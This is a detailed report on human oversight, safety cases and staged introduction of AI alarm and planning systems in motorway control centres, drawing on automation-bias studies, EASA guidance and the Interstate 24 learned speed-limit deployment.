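Operators also have to deal with other alarms in the same time. In the earlier example of a control centre with 100 false and 17 correct alarms a day, the chance that another alarm arrives during any 180 seconds is about 22%, if alarms come at random. With three false alarms a day instead of 100, the chance is about 4%.

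Reordering the steps can relieve much of the pressure. Closing lane 1 is right whatever the lorry is carrying, so the operator can do it as soon as the camera confirms the lane, 90 seconds after the lorry stops. The operator then finishes the rest of the plan at 225 seconds, 15 seconds later than before, because they set signals twice. But lane 1 closes two minutes earlier, so at 600 vehicles an hour, 20 fewer vehicles approach the lorry in an open lane. A planner should therefore release the urgent, low-risk action separately instead of having the operator approve everything at once.

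### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

The most worrying result comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

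Other studies find a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in another 29, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so it is not the rate at which pathologists followed wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

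*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point. Wrong AI advice misled 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training may explain their lower figure, but the groups differed in other ways, and the experiment did not test errors of omission.

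*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain the spread. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own job. The mammogram experiment is a clear exception, probably because a radiologist cannot quickly prove a rating right or wrong.

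Difficulty of checking also matters in a control centre, where the closure beside the tunnel is much harder to catch than a false alarm. The effort of correcting an error matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A planner that lets operators accept a plan with one click but makes them fill in a form to change it would create the same problem.

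Morar's second experiment is the closest to the operator's job. Nineteen students each completed 128 trials with a computer that was right in either 25% or 81% of cases. Nobody told them how reliable it was or whether their answers were correct, but they still relied on it more when it was more reliable. Their answers were correct in about 90% of trials with the less reliable computer and 94% with the more reliable one, so people and computer together did better than the computer alone.

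The averages imply that the students handled at least 87% of faulty trials correctly when faults were common, but this minimum drops to about 68% when faults were rarer. Even then, 19% of trials were faulty. A planner good enough to buy would be wrong much less often, so the experiment cannot show how well people would check it.

### Why false alarms and rare errors weaken the check

If 85% of alarms are false, as in the example with 117 alarms a day, there is about a one in five chance that the next ten are all false. An operator who has just checked ten empty lanes has good reason to finish a phone call before checking the eleventh. That delay does harm if the eleventh alarm is for the lorry. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research on automation, calls this disuse and names false alarms as a frequent cause. James and colleagues also found that excessive false alarms lead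 operators to distrust the technology and disengage from it.

The English control-centre software also lets operators suppress alerts from chosen sections of road. This is sensible while a faulty radar awaits repair, but it also hides alerts about vehicles that really have stopped there. A control centre should give each suppression an end time and show it to the next shift.

Rare errors have the opposite effect, because each successful plan makes checking seem less worthwhile. If a planner is wrong in 1% of cases and an operator handles 20 plans a month, the operator will see a wrong plan about once every five months. At 60 seconds a check, finding one error takes an average of 100 minutes of checking. If the planner is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, it takes almost 17 hours. The operator notices the delay from every check but may never catch an error.

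A better planner can therefore improve safety less than expected from its test results. In the earlier example, the planner was wrong in 5% of cases and operators caught 80% of the errors, so they carried out a wrong plan in 1% of cases. If an upgrade made the planner wrong in only 1% of cases, a fivefold improvement, but operators then caught only 20% of the errors, they would still carry out a wrong plan in 0.8% of cases.

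Operators also cannot judge reliability well from experience if they never learn about some of the system's errors. Morar's students could work out the right answer from the screen in every trial, but in a control centre, a vehicle that the system missed may drive away before anyone sees it. In an English trial of stopped vehicle detection, operators' perceived detection rate differed from the recorded rate, and the evaluators saw a possible need for training.

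Early experience may be especially important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varies early experience in an experiment with 386 participants and both GPT-5 and human advisers. The adviser argues for the right answer in all four opening trials or only two, and participants learn the correct answer each time. A control centre could similarly train new operators with a planner that makes visible mistakes in the first sessions, instead of a demonstration in which everything works.

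### Four designs and what they cost in time

The delays below are illustrative and apply to the lorry, with ten vehicles a minute on its carriageway.

| Design | Extra delay before a closure | Vehicles that arrive meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides before seeing the plan | 30 seconds | 5 |
| System shows evidence and uncertainty | 10 seconds, or a saving | About 2 |
| Second person confirms | 60 seconds | 10 |
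| Automatic, reversible warning | None | None |

The operator enters their choice of carriageway and closures before seeing the planner's. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to commit before they see advice reduces over-reliance. The evidence from road traffic is less clear. Morar tested both orders and found no difference in accuracy or in how often people matched the computer's answer, but Morar and Baber (2017) report in the abstract of the published version, *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, that the order did affect performance. A control centre should not assume a benefit without testing for it.

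People who commit first may also defend a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies this problem by having people record a guess and their confidence in it before they question a language model. Deciding first is still useful in practice because the log then includes the operator's own judgement and every disagreement with the planner. For the lorry, the operator would only need to record the carriageway and the point where opposite traffic should stop.

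**Showing evidence.** Explanations do not reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone. In Morar's second experiment, the computer gave reasons in some trials and the students had to give theirs. The median time rose from about 6 to 9.5 seconds, and accuracy fell slightly with the more reliable computer. Some students treated the reasons as a separate task.

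A picture that shows the error should work better than a paragraph of reasons. The planner could draw the expected queue on the map, with the tunnel mouth and the time the queue would reach it. If that cuts the comparison from 40 seconds to 10, the display saves the operator more time than it takes up. It should also mark anything unconfirmed, such as the load.

Making the screen too convenient can be risky. In Morar's third experiment, a display that grouped related information made people faster, but the accuracy of their decisions then depended on the computer's reliability. The published version, *Ecological interface design, the proximity compatibility principle* (2019), confirms that people adapted to the computer's reliability without feedback. The control centre should therefore test a new display with both wrong and correct plans.

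A second operator helps most when they check for errors independently of the first. Two operators who each catch 80% of errors independently will together catch 96%, but if the second simply trusts the first, they still catch 80% and the response is a minute slower. The second operator should therefore start from the camera and the map, without seeing the first one's decision. The AI Act requires the provider to plan for two-person verification only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so a road operator would be choosing this design voluntarily.

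English and Dutch control centres already assign verification and action to different operators, so a second check would be easier to introduce there. Austrian centres usually have at least two operators on duty, and a second check could occupy all of them. A second check makes sense for closures that could trap traffic, such as the one near the tunnel, but not for closing lane 1.

**Automatic warnings.** In England, radar alerts already set warning signs automatically. Only this one of the four designs removes delay, but it also shows drivers false warnings. The automated action also has to be easy to undo. An operator can clear a warning sign in seconds, but cannot quickly undo a closure that has left vehicles standing in a tunnel.

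For the lorry, the best combination is probably an automatic warning, a lane closure that one operator confirms on camera, and a check by a second person before any action on the opposite carriageway. The longest check then applies only to the action that could do the most harm, and it happens after the lorry's own lane has closed.

### Whether oversight can be the main safeguard

Supporters of oversight can point out that operators have information no planner has. A driver may say on the phone that the tank is leaking, or a traffic officer may report that a diversion is already blocked. People can also recognise that an incident is unlike anything in the training data. Morar's students gave the right answer 90% of the time, using advice that was right 25% of the time. Removing the machine to avoid automation bias would also remove its benefits. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated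 Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people supervising a simulated process did better with an automated aid than without one, at both the main task and a secondary task.

Accountability matters too, because police and fire crews need someone in the control centre who can explain a closure and change it. Morar cites researchers who believe authority should always remain with the human, and others who would have people and computers share both authority and responsibility.

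Critics reply that regulators rely on oversight without knowing whether it works. People corrected many errors in the experiments, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in arguing that there is no evidence that oversight works. But those errors were common, and the participants had little else to do. There is no evidence that operators catch rare errors at 02:10, during a phone call.

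The more serious criticism is that approval can shift blame to the operator, the person with the least chance of preventing the accident. Suppose the operator accepts the closure beside the tunnel after eight seconds and a collision follows. The log records that a trained person with authority approved the plan. The supplier can say that the operator was free to reject it, and the road operator can point to the training record. Yet the operator had two other calls, and nothing on the screen showed the tunnel.

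Article 14 partly supports the critics. It describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, "in particular" those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. On that reading, a supplier cannot use the operator's approval to make up for a planner that it has not tested properly. The argument about integrity levels supports the same conclusion, since a human check can be credited only for the errors it catches.

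### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful figure is the error-catch rate, the share of wrong plans that operators reject or correct. Testers can measure it by planting errors in replayed incidents on a simulator. They should plant errors in live work only if separate software prevents anyone from carrying out a plan that contains one. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90% of errors, testers need 29 catches out of 29, or 45 out of 46.

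Planted errors have to be rare, or operators will expect them. If one plan in 50 contains a planted error, including 29 errors takes 1,450 plans. Ten operators could check 145 plans each over several shifts. At two minutes a plan, that is just under five hours per person. Some of those shifts should be at night, with phone calls and other alarms. The result would apply to the group as a whole, so it could still hide one operator who misses most errors.

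The test also needs to include incidents that the system misses. Testers can remove the alarm for a stopped vehicle from a replayed incident and record how long the operator takes to find the vehicle. Comparing this time with the time taken by operators who never had the system would show whether people have stopped looking for incidents themselves. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) makes a similar comparison in a simulated chemical plant, where one group has an AI suggestion box and the other works from the written procedures.

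The override rate, the share of plans that operators change or reject, is easy to collect but easy to misread. A rate of 2% could mean the planner is excellent or nobody is checking. If tests show the planner is wrong in 5% of cases, an override rate of 2% means operators catch at most 40% of its errors. A high rate does not prove that operators are checking well either, since participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* often rejected correct advice. Reviewers should examine a sample of both accepted and rejected plans without knowing what the operator decided.

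Response times show whether operators had time to check a plan before accepting it. The road operator can count acceptances made in less than the minimum time needed for a check, and can also compare response times for correct plans with those for wrong ones planted as tests. *Modelling Human Use of Automated Advice* reports that incorrect advice makes people slower as well as less accurate. If operators accept wrong plans as quickly as correct ones, they have probably not noticed any conflict.

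Results should be reported separately for each hazard. Suppose operators catch 45 of 46 plans that name the wrong carriageway, but only 14 of 46 that would leave traffic standing in the tunnel. Oversight then works as a main safeguard against the first error but not the second, so the road operator needs software that blocks plans with the second error before an operator sees them. A road operator that knows from a fair test that its staff catch only 30% of these tunnel errors also has little basis for blaming an operator who misses one.

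## The safety case and staged introduction

Each measurement so far covers one part of the system: the share of stopped vehicles it detects, the share of its plans that are unsafe, or the share of wrong plans that operators catch. A road operator has to combine these measurements to decide whether the system may advise anyone. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller, testable claims, and attaches evidence to each.

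Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches. This makes gaps easy to see, because a branch without evidence ends in an unsupported claim.

### A safety case for the lorry

Suppose a road operator wants to use the alarm and the planner on 50 km of motorway that includes the tunnel. The top claim could be that "operators who use the system handle stopped vehicles on this road at least as safely as they do now, for drivers, traffic officers and emergency crews alike." The claim covers each group separately, as a GG 104 assessment does.

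The claim holds only under stated operating conditions, for example:

- The incident is a stopped vehicle, and no other incident is in progress within 5 km.
- A working camera covers the place, and its latest image is less than ten seconds old.
- At least two operators are on duty.
- The software version and the tunnel map are the ones that testers approved.

Outside these conditions the planner should give no plan. The table divides the top claim into five smaller ones.

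| Part | Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The system has the right carriageway and lane | Survey of every camera's label and direction | One camera with the directions reversed |
| Model | It detects at least 80% of stopped vehicles, by night too, and fewer than 1% of its plans are unsafe | Footage checks; 299 new cases without an unsafe plan | Failures concentrated near the tunnel |
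| Interface | Operators can see which facts nobody has confirmed | Timed simulator trials | Two operators read the same screen differently |
| Operator | Operators catch at least 90% of the errors left to them | Planted errors, counted by hazard | Operators accept plans too fast to have checked them |
| Fallback | Operators notice a failure and cope as well as before | Unannounced drills with the system off | Searches take longer than before installation |

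The claim about operators covers only the "errors left to them" because separate software has to block closures that would leave traffic standing in the tunnel.

Suppose the planner recommends a dangerous closure in 1% of incidents near the tunnel, and the blocking software misses 5% of those. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan reaches the operator in 0.05% of incidents, or one in 2,000. But both use the same incident location. If a camera is labelled with the wrong carriageway, the planner chooses the wrong closure and the software checks it against the wrong side of the map, so it may miss the error. If 0.5% of incidents have a wrong label, a dangerous plan could reach the operator in about one incident in 200.

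The location data are therefore the largest source of error. On these figures, halving the planner's own error rate would reduce the total only from 0.55% to about 0.53%. A second source for the location, such as radar or a marker post number read out by the driver, would reduce it much more and probably cost less than a better model.

### Limits around the model

Training alone cannot guarantee that a model obeys a rule. *MARVEL* (2023), a simulation study of learned speed limits, gave the model a large penalty whenever the speed limit fell too sharply from one sign to the next. The penalty did not rule out violations, so the researchers added a layer that removes forbidden options before the model chooses. A planner can be restricted in a similar way.

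The planner chooses from a fixed menu of actions that the road operator has approved, such as closing a named lane at a named sign. This prevents a language model from inventing an action, such as telling drivers to reverse out of the tunnel. Engineers can review each action separately, but a plan that combines individually safe actions can still be unsafe. Twelve actions allow 4,096 combinations, before counting the different orders and places in which they could be carried out.

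Conventional software checks the planner's finished plan against the written procedures in the emergency plan. For example, it blocks sending a recovery crew before anyone has identified the load, or making a closure that would stop traffic inside the tunnel. It should show the operator which rule the plan broke. If it silently repaired the plan instead, the operator would see a sensible recommendation and would not know that the planner had failed.

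Enforcing one rule can also break another. Suppose one rule limits the drop between neighbouring signs to 10 mph, and a later rule caps the second sign at 55 mph. A sequence of 70 and 60 passes the first rule, but the cap changes it to 70 and 55, a drop of 15 mph. The final plan should therefore go through every check again.

In 90 seconds, a queue can grow by about 500 m, which is half the distance from the lorry to the tunnel. The software should therefore reject a queue position that is 90 seconds old, because it is useless for deciding where to stop traffic. If radar places the lorry on one carriageway and the camera label places it on the other, the planner should show the conflict and recommend only what is safe in both cases, such as a lower speed limit in both directions.

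The planner abstains from giving a plan when its confidence is too low. Suppose it would be wrong in 50 of 1,000 incidents. If it withholds the 100 plans with the lowest confidence, and 35 of those are wrong, 15 wrong plans remain among 900, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%. Operators also miss 65 correct plans. The benefit of abstention depends on whether low-confidence plans are more likely to be wrong, which testers have to measure. When the planner abstains, the screen must display "no recommendation" instead of a blank panel.

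### Methods for the machine-learning parts

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method for the data and model branches. They developed AMLAS at the University of York, and it consists of a process and a set of reusable argument patterns. For an alarm that recognises stopped vehicles on camera, its six stages would work as follows:

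1. **Scoping:** describe what the model does in the wider system and which hazards it affects.
2. **Safety requirements:** turn "find stopped vehicles in time" into something testable, such as a detection rate for dark lorries at 300 m.
3. **Data management:** specify the images needed, including unlit vehicles and wet lenses, and show that the dataset contains them.
4. **Model learning:** record how the developers trained the model and why they chose it.
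5. **Verification:** test it on data that the developers did not use.
6. **Deployment:** show that it still works with the real cameras, network and control-centre software.

The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency brake. That is a lot of paperwork for one component, but most of it would also help a provider write the technical documentation the AI Act requires.

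AMLAS suits the alarm better than the planner. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before use, and that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, as ExpressMind partly was, falls outside that description. In addition, a rule against filling the tunnel with traffic restricts what a plan may contain, and a high average score cannot show that every plan complies.

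The standards bodies ISO and IEC approach the problem through functional safety, the field covered by IEC 61508. Their report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The lorry alarm is an example of the first. The planner with its blocking software resembles the second, although the planner controls nothing until an operator accepts the plan. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with it as it would with a standard.

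ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part keeps the same three uses. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the examples part on 11 April 2026, and the draft needs further approval before publication. For now, a road operator can use TR 5469 to organise its questions, and should be suspicious of a supplier that advertises a certificate under either document.

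### How aviation grades its requirements

Aviation has gone further in deciding how much evidence each kind of AI needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how far it assists or replaces a person. The table combines the levels in EASA's March 2024 concept paper with Level 0, which EASA (2026) describes in a conference paper. The table's road examples are inferences.

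| Level | Role of the AI | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to decisions | Annual traffic statistics |
| 1A | Helps a person obtain or analyse information | Alarm, queue forecast |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | Planner |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Planner that sets the signs after one click |
| 2B | Takes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Automatic warning that the operator can cancel |
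| 3A | Acts by itself, and a person steps in after an alert | Automatic closure that nobody watches continuously |
| 3B | Acts with no person involved | Automatic closure with no override |

The boundary between 1B and 2A matters most for decision support. At Level 1B, the operator chooses a plan and carries it out. If one click accepts the plan and the software sets every sign, EASA's description of Level 2A fits better, even though a person made the decision. A note in the concept paper allows some automatic action at Level 1, so the boundary is not entirely clear, but EASA asks applicants in doubt to assume the higher level. A product with several functions takes the level of its most capable one, so a supplier that added one-click closure to an alarm would raise the level of the whole product.

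EASA also limits machine learning according to how serious a failure would be. It will initially refuse models trained on labelled data in the most critical classes of software, because developers cannot yet meet some of the objectives for those classes. The limit is stricter for models that learn from unlabelled data. A road operator could similarly exclude closures near tunnels from the AI's advice until it has evidence from easier incidents.

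Evidence should also increase with reliance. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An alarm that an operator confirms on a working camera is close to the first case. A recommended closure beside the tunnel belongs in the second, even if the operator has formal authority to reject it.

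Some of aviation's approach does not transfer to roads. An aviation authority can refuse approval before a system enters service, whereas ORR does not approve control-centre software. Air traffic controllers speak by radio to pilots who expect instructions, but a road operator cannot speak to drivers approaching an incident and does not know who will obey a sign. EASA also requires AI to add no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. An AI planner usually has no equivalent, so it has to be compared with operators using a manual.

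EASA's texts are still changing. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a further proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August. The 2024 issue remains the finished version for Levels 1 and 2.

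### Four stages of introduction

The road operator can collect the remaining evidence while limiting the effects of any mistake. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the road operator should set its own before each stage begins.

| Stage | Who sees the output | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Testers | Fixed software version; written list of unsafe advice | 299 new cases with no unsafe plan, plus a separate set for each dangerous type |
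| Shadow operation | Reviewers | Replay passed; live data arrive on time | Detection target met; 299 live plans with no unsafe one |
| Advice on limited incidents | Trained operators | Planted-error test and fallback drill passed | 300 plans with no unsafe one carried out; lanes close no later than before |
| Wider use | All operators | Separate evidence for each new condition | None, because monitoring continues |

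Replaying logged incidents costs little and can cover rare events, but testers must feed in each fact at the time it originally reached the control centre. If the log first records a lorry's load at 02:25, a planner given that information at 02:11 has an unfair advantage. Replay also becomes unreliable once the planner recommends something different from what the operators did. If they closed lane 1 at 02:14, the later traffic data reflect that closure and can't show what the queue would have been under a different plan.

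In shadow operation, the system runs on live data, and its output is recorded but hidden from the operators responding to incidents. This tests the system under conditions that replay cannot test, such as late messages, dirty lenses and recently moved cameras. With 100 stopped vehicles a month and a detection rate of 80%, the planner would produce about 80 plans a month, so 299 plans would take almost four months. Even 299 plans may not include one for a dangerous load near the tunnel, so shadow operation cannot replace the written cases for rare incidents.

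The road operator also has to decide what to do when the shadow system detects a stopped lorry that nobody else has noticed. Leaving the driver unprotected to avoid affecting the test would be indefensible. A reviewer outside the control room could watch the alarms, confirm any stopped vehicle on camera and phone the control-room operators if they have not responded within a minute. The log should record each vehicle reported this way as one that the operators had not yet found.

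Operators never see the shadow output, so this stage provides no evidence about how advice changes their behaviour. That evidence comes from the next stage, which should begin with incidents where a wrong plan does little harm and is easy to spot. Daytime breakdowns within view of a working camera and more than 5 km from a tunnel would be suitable, but the lorry at 02:10 would not.

If the planner is available on a randomly chosen half of the shifts, the other half provide a fair comparison. Suppose 40 incidents a month qualify and the time to close a lane has a standard deviation of one minute. After three months, with 60 incidents in each group, the road operator would know the difference in average closure time to within about 21 seconds. Evidence about unsafe plans takes longer to gather. With advice on only half the shifts, collecting 300 plans would take 15 months, and a road operator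 in a hurry will be tempted to stop early.

Use should expand one condition at a time, first to night, then to heavy vehicles, then to the approach to the tunnel. If an operator carries out an unsafe plan, the system should return to shadow operation for that type of incident until someone has found the cause.

### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

The best-documented deployment of this kind is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent ... Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has set speed limits at 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles since 8 March 2024. The model posts limits automatically, which goes beyond decision support, but its designers also had to keep a learned model within fixed rules.

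Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the model by reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator, rewarding it for speed limits that suited the traffic, slowed drivers gradually and did not hold them up unnecessarily. From 1 January 2024 it ran on live data without controlling any signs, a form of shadow operation. Each new version goes through about a month of testing on live data, then an acceptance test with the traffic centre's software. The team had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024. Their paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, also measures how far real traffic data differed from the simulation and reports that the model coped with the difference.

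The model can choose only 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. A mask removes any choice that would make drivers slow by more than 10 mph between one gantry and the next. Three further guards can then change the result:

- Speed matching keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic.
- A cap enforces lower legal limits on certain stretches and any limit that operators set for roadworks.
- A smoothing rule removes a single higher limit between two lower ones.

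The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them. The table shows how often each guard acted in the first six months, as a percentage of about 34 million decisions, broken down by direction and time.

| Gantries and time | Model's choice stood | Speed matching | Legal cap | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all gantries | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| Eastbound, all gantries | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
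| Westbound, 70 mph gantries only | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, 70 mph gantries only | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, 70 mph gantries, peak hours | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The headline figure, that the model runs without intervention "up to 98%" of the time, excludes the gantries with lower legal limits. The model kept choosing 70 mph at those gantries because its designers had treated every site alike. Across all 67 gantries, the guards changed roughly 16% of decisions, or more than five million. Most of these changes were harmless corrections of a known mismatch. The eastbound peak is more informative, because the guards intervened in 13.5% of decisions during that period, more than five times the all-day rate for the same gantries. The percentages also leave out the mask's effect, because a choice that the mask has already restricted counts as the model's own.

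Rule checks could block few of a planner's plans overall and still need to block one in eight of its tunnel plans. A road operator should therefore ask for interventions to be broken down by guard, place and time of day.

The Tennessee researchers also showed how much a result depends on the data used to judge it. The model appeared to warn drivers of slow traffic in 98.0% of the cases that needed a warning when they judged it with the same radar data it receives. The figure fell to 88.6% when they used detailed speeds from a separate network of 276 cameras, which made the share of missed warnings almost six times as high as in the radar-based check. The older rule-based system, by then running in the background for comparison, reached 74.4%, so the learned model was still clearly better.

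Some staff at the traffic centre began to treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as a sign of an incident and to look for it on camera, a use that nobody had planned. They did this because the model responded to unusual congestion within a minute on average, while the centre's own records of those events began more than nine minutes after the start. This is sensible, but the model reacts to slow traffic, so like wire loops it could miss the lorry at 02:10. A safety case for the speed limits would not cover this use, so the road operator would have to extend the case or tell staff what the system cannot detect.

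### Whether safety cases are one-sided

Critics object that whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe. The supplier wants to sell the system and the project manager has a deadline, so both will find supporting evidence more easily than evidence against. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a general belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the safety case.

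The crash figures from Interstate 24 show how easily a safety case could look favourable without any invented numbers. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that speed limits cut the crash rate by 26%. Their detailed results show that crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, at times when the system showed reduced limits or would have shown them. Crashes at other times rose by 12%, and the 26% appears to be the sum of this rise and the 14% fall. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 a month before to 42.3 after, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

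In the first year of variable speed limits, the learned model controlled the signs for only the last 15 weeks, so most of that year's result reflects the older system. USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14% reduction from a year and a half of data. But USDOT's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2026) lists other changes to the corridor between 2018 and 2025, including emergency pull-offs and longer ramps, which could account for some of the reduction.

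Secondary crashes halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. That fall is too large to put down to chance, though the other changes could have contributed. The researchers call all the crash results preliminary, and they published the numbers on which these objections are based. Vanderbilt University's publicity article *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* is less careful, presenting the share of decisions that passed the guards as "98% effectiveness".

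Defenders of safety cases reply that the author of a safety case can be required to record the evidence against each claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. The paper reports two workshops held to look for defeaters, with British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany. For the lorry, one defeater would be "the planner and the blocking software use the same wrong location". The safety case's author then has to answer it with evidence, narrow the claim, or leave it open for the person who decides whether to accept the risk.

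This is a good reply only if someone other than the author looks for the defeaters. A supplier could list 20 easy ones and omit the camera labels. An independent reviewer should write a separate list before reading the supplier's. The reviewer should also have access to the raw logs as well as the summary, and the budget to rerun some tests. Experienced operators and fire officers should take part because they know about incidents that are missing from the test set.

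Independent review is harder to arrange on roads than in aviation, because reviews under GG 104 and conformity assessments of road systems under the AI Act are internal. In European tunnels, the independent safety officer could review the closures. Elsewhere, the road operator would have to provide for an independent reviewer in the contract and give them the right to publish an unresolved objection and to hold the system at its current stage until someone answers the objection.

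## Keeping the system safe in service

The evidence in a safety case covers one software version, on one road, over a few months. The software, the road and the way operators use the system all change after approval, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should. A camera bracket slips, trees grow in front of a radar, roadworks move a lane, or the supplier retrains the model. Operators who have seen 200 good plans check the next one less carefully. An approval therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner.

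### How performance drifts

National Highways requires its SVD radar to cover at least 95% of the motorways without a hard shoulder. Vegetation can reduce that coverage, so ORR asked the company to measure how coverage changes over time. The company was still developing a method in 2025.

Alarm counts alone are a poor way to monitor the system because they cannot show whether the road or the detector has changed. National Highways finished adding 151 emergency areas in March 2025, which gave drivers more places to stop, yet it now records more stops in live lanes than before the work. One possible reason is that better equipment detects more of them.

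Alarm counts are even less useful for detecting a fault in a single camera. In the first section's example, 50 cameras produce 150 alarms a month, or three each. If alarms come at random, a working camera has a 5% chance of a silent month, so two or three of 50 working cameras would be silent in a typical month. Comparing each camera's view with a stored reference image every day would detect a slipped bracket much sooner.

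Replacing equipment also brings years of small changes. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that the company missed its commitment to renew signs, partly because new systems were hard to connect to old infrastructure. An AI system on such a network will receive data from a changing mix of old and new devices, and each time a device is replaced, someone could record the wrong carriageway for it.

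Staff's ability to catch the system's errors can also change over time, so the road operator should repeat the planted-error test, perhaps once a year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened the general duty on providers and deployers from ensuring their staff's AI literacy to supporting it. The separate duty to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

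### Availability and outages

SVD was available 98.7% of the time in 2025, against an internal target of 98%. This means the average radar was out of use for about 114 hours that year, or almost five days. The target allows 175 hours.

Availability has to be combined with coverage and the detection rate. If the radar covers only the required 95% of the road and detects 85% of the vehicles that stop there, the share of all stops that produce an alarm is:

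0.987 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.797

That is slightly below 80%, although each of the three figures meets its own target. Actual coverage may be better than the minimum.

The radar is also the most dependable part of the chain. On average across ORR's monthly figures, cameras were available 98.1% of the time, signals 93.4% and message signs 90.8%. The average message sign was out of use for about 800 hours, seven times as long as the average radar. A supplier's promise of 99.9% software availability is therefore of little value to a driver who depends on the sign.

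Averages also don't show which equipment fails together. If radar and cameras failed independently, a given place would be without both for about two hours a year. On 28 June 2025, a power failure between junctions 24 and 25 of the M25 affected both along about 1.3 km, as well as the queue sensors, signs and signals. It lasted 33 hours and 40 minutes, which independent failures would take about 16 years to add up to. National Highways lowered speeds and sent traffic officers to patrol.

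A system fault on 2 April 2025 affected cameras nationwide, except in the Dartford and Hindhead tunnels, and then all the emergency roadside telephones. The outage lasted three and a half hours, and the company again used lower speeds and patrols. Camera availability for that month was still 98.1%, higher than in any of the previous three months. ORR does not list the radar among the affected equipment, so radar alarms probably continued. A camera-based AI alarm would have failed at the same time as the cameras operators use to check the road.

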